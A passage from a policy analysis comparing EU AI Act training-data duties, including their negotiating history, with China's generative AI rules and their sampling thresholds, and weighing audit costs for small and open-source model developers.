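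Providers could use only data sets that were subject to appropriate data governance. In particular, they had to check whether their data sources were suitable, look for possible biases and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They also had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database, and write extensive documentation for downstream providers. These duties also applied to open-source models.

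Article 28b required much less than Article 10. Providers had to examine their sources and deal with the biases they found, but their data did not have to be representative, complete or free of errors. The article also did not specify what the sources had to be suitable for. The benchmark was the generally acknowledged state of the art, including any relevant standards, so a provider would have had to do roughly what careful developers already did.

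This would still have helped the software company. The model provider would have had to look for biases and act on them, and a check that ignored age would have been hard to defend once customers were known to use the model for hiring. But the provider could have run one weak test and called it appropriate, and without an agreed method, the AI Office would have struggled to prove that it wasn't.

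Parliament also wanted to extend the duty to help a customer that takes over a system, so that it covered foundation models built directly into high-risk systems. The Act doesn't go that far, even after the Omnibus. Another article Parliament proposed would have made unfair contract terms on the supply of AI components unenforceable if a company imposed them on a small firm. One example was a term that let the supplier alone decide whether the information it provided met the contract. Small companies now have only the promise of voluntary model terms.

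### Why documentation survived

In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, describes their alternative as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The three countries argued in a joint paper, quoted by TechInformed, that the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology. Their proposal would have required developers to publish model cards. Two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, had pressed for lighter rules.

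This resembles the argument of Hacker and colleagues, but without their minimum standards for the models themselves.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) followed with a compromise text dated 28 November. The Spanish Council Presidency described the text as containing "only very limited obligations" for models. Providers would have to evaluate and document their models, inform downstream providers and publish a summary of the training data, but they would no longer have a duty to govern data. The text kept one rule from the Council's plan, that general-purpose systems customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose had to meet adapted high-risk requirements. The final Act dropped this rule too.

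The Presidency's note gives no reason for removing the data duty. Pressure from three large member states is the obvious explanation, but it also helped that hardly anyone opposed documentation. Parliament had asked for it, and the three governments' model cards were a form of it. Microsoft (2023) supported documentation for downstream providers, including a description of data sources, and asked only to replace "extensive" with "appropriate". Engler and Renda had recommended soft commitments for model providers a year earlier. A duty to have good data would have required the negotiators to agree on what counted as good data, and they had only a few weeks left.

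Parliament's two concerns survived in a weaker form. Annex XI requires the provider only to describe measures to detect unsuitable sources and methods to detect bias. Teichmann writes that Article 53 requires appropriate data governance measures, but that description is closer to Article 28b than to the adopted text.

### China's rules on training data

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to improve the quality of training data and make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An April 2023 draft would have required providers to guarantee these qualities. Chinese regulators softened an absolute standard, much as the EU did with its requirement that data be "free of errors".

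The measures don't explain how to assess any of this. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a separate set of security requirements was meant to supply the practical detail. Their successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is only recommended, but it supports the official filing that services able to influence public opinion go through.

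The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. For training data, 29 of them count as "illegal and unhealthy" content, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, nine types of discrimination and breaches of privacy. The main thresholds are:

| What the provider or evaluator checks | Sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | Reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
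| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords or classifiers | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, by hand and by software | At least 1,000 test questions each | At least 90% acceptable |

The 5% and 90% limits are in the main text, while the sample sizes and the 96% and 98% rates come from an appendix of reference methods. Providers must also filter all their training data before use.

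This works without a purpose because the list of prohibited content sets the standard instead. An evaluator can count how many of 4,000 documents contain something on the list without knowing whether the model will rank CVs or translate recipes. The sample also doesn't have to grow with the corpus. If 96% of the sample passes, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points whether the corpus has a million documents or a billion.

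The drawback is that the state decides what counts as a defect. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard, notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. An EU version would need a different list of defects, though it could include child sexual abuse material and planted documents without much dispute.

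### What the Chinese thresholds miss

A German corpus could pass all these data checks without any CVs from people over 55. Age discrimination is on the list, so a page that insults older workers counts against the corpus, but the absence of older workers does not. The standard's diversity clause requires multiple sources for each language and each type of data. An evaluator checks this by counting sources, so several websites full of graduates' CVs would be enough.

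Filtering could even make the data less representative. The keyword library must contain at least 100 terms for each type of discrimination, and a crude filter might remove older people's accounts of unfair treatment because the accounts quote the insults. The earlier experiments with pre-training filters suggest that the overall effect would be hard to predict.

The output test has a similar weakness because it sets a single pass rate for all risks. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on age discrimination. With those minimums, a random draw of 1,000 questions would include about 25 on age discrimination. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%, above the required 90%.

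Sampling is also poor at finding rare defects. If a billion documents include 250 planted ones, roughly the number that sufficed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing even one. To address this, the standard separately requires regular inspection of the model for hidden faults.

The remaining two of the 31 risks are grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user. They concern services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information, so even in this standard, judging accuracy depends partly on what the service is for.

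### Which of Article 10's criteria work at model level

| Requirement in Article 10 | Can a developer check it before anyone fixes a use? | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Record of origin | Yes | Licences, collection records, sites that forbid crawling |
| Freedom from errors | Partly | Garbled, duplicated or planted text |
| Examination for bias | Partly | Stereotypes in the text, results of standard tests on the model |
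| Relevance | Hardly | Variety of sources |
| Representativeness and completeness | No | Coverage, such as the amount of text in each language |
| Fit with the setting of use | No | Nothing useful |

A law could therefore set binding rules for the first two rows now. It could also set coverage targets, but these would need a political decision about which languages or groups matter, and meeting them wouldn't show that the data suit any given product. If the EU required a billion words of text by or about people over 55, that text might still contain little about their careers in Austrian accounting.

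Bias is the hardest item in the table to turn into a rule, because a provider that finds stereotypes in its data cannot reliably remove them by choosing different text. Compulsory discrimination tests, as suggested earlier for models with systemic risk, would be easier to enforce, but they would regulate the model's behaviour rather than its data.

### Who could check, and at what cost

Under all the European versions, the provider does most of the checking itself. An outsider can easily repeat a Chinese-style sample check if the outsider draws the sample, since a provider could choose 4,000 clean pages. In the EU, the AI Office could draw the sample, or a trusted auditor could draw it and report only the pass rate.

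Sampling is cheap. At a minute per document, a person can check 4,000 documents in about 67 hours. Screening a tenth of a very large corpus by software costs more, but the provider has to run filters over all of it anyway. Work on bias can cost far more, because a provider often has to train another model to see whether a change in the data helped. If a full training run costs €10 million and each trial run costs 1% of that, ten comparisons add €1 million.

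Simple checks can still be hard to pass. Under the appendix to the Chinese standard, an evaluator draws at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus, and every sampled item with personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If 0.1% of the items in the corpus contained personal information without a legal basis, the chance of a clean sample would be about 2% (0.999^4000). In a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, CSET doubts that authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, given the fierce competition in the Chinese industry.

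The Chinese standard does offer one practical idea for the EU. A provider that buys training data must review the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, and can't use the data if the seller won't make any. By contrast, under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the software company can keep using a supplier's model while it argues about what the supplier owes it. An EU version of the Chinese rule would let a model provider refuse badly documented data without losing out to competitors that accept them. Applying the same rule to models, though, could leave a small company with no usable model.

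### Small and open-source developers

The options would affect small developers very differently:

| Rule | Independent small companies | Open-source developers |
|---|---|---|
| Council, 2022 | Exempt | Covered |
| Parliament, 2023 | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese standard | Covered if they offer a service to the public | Covered if they offer a service, but apparently not if they only publish a model for download |
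| AI Act as adopted | Covered, with a simpler public summary | Mostly exempt from documentation, but not from the public summary |

Parliament's version would have been hardest to comply with for a university group that publishes a model for free. Such a group can manage to check its sources, but running a quality management system and keeping records for ten years is harder with two-year research contracts. Engler and Renda had wanted the Act to explicitly exempt the publication of free and open-source software.

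Teichmann justifies lighter duties for open models on the ground that developers can no longer influence how people use a model once they have released it. This is a good reason not to make a developer answer for a recruitment tool that someone else builds with the model, but a weak reason to exempt the developer from checking its training data, which it chose before giving up control. Teichmann also warns that a broad exemption leaves powerful models uncovered, while a narrow one could deter useful open development.

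If a developer publishes its data along with its model, as the Allen Institute for AI does, anyone can draw 4,000 documents and count the bad ones, so a law could exempt the developer from formal checks at little risk. If it publishes only the model's parameters, outsiders can't inspect the data any better than they can with a commercial model. A sampling rule could reasonably apply to both these developers and commercial providers, and the 67 hours of reading would not deter many small developers.
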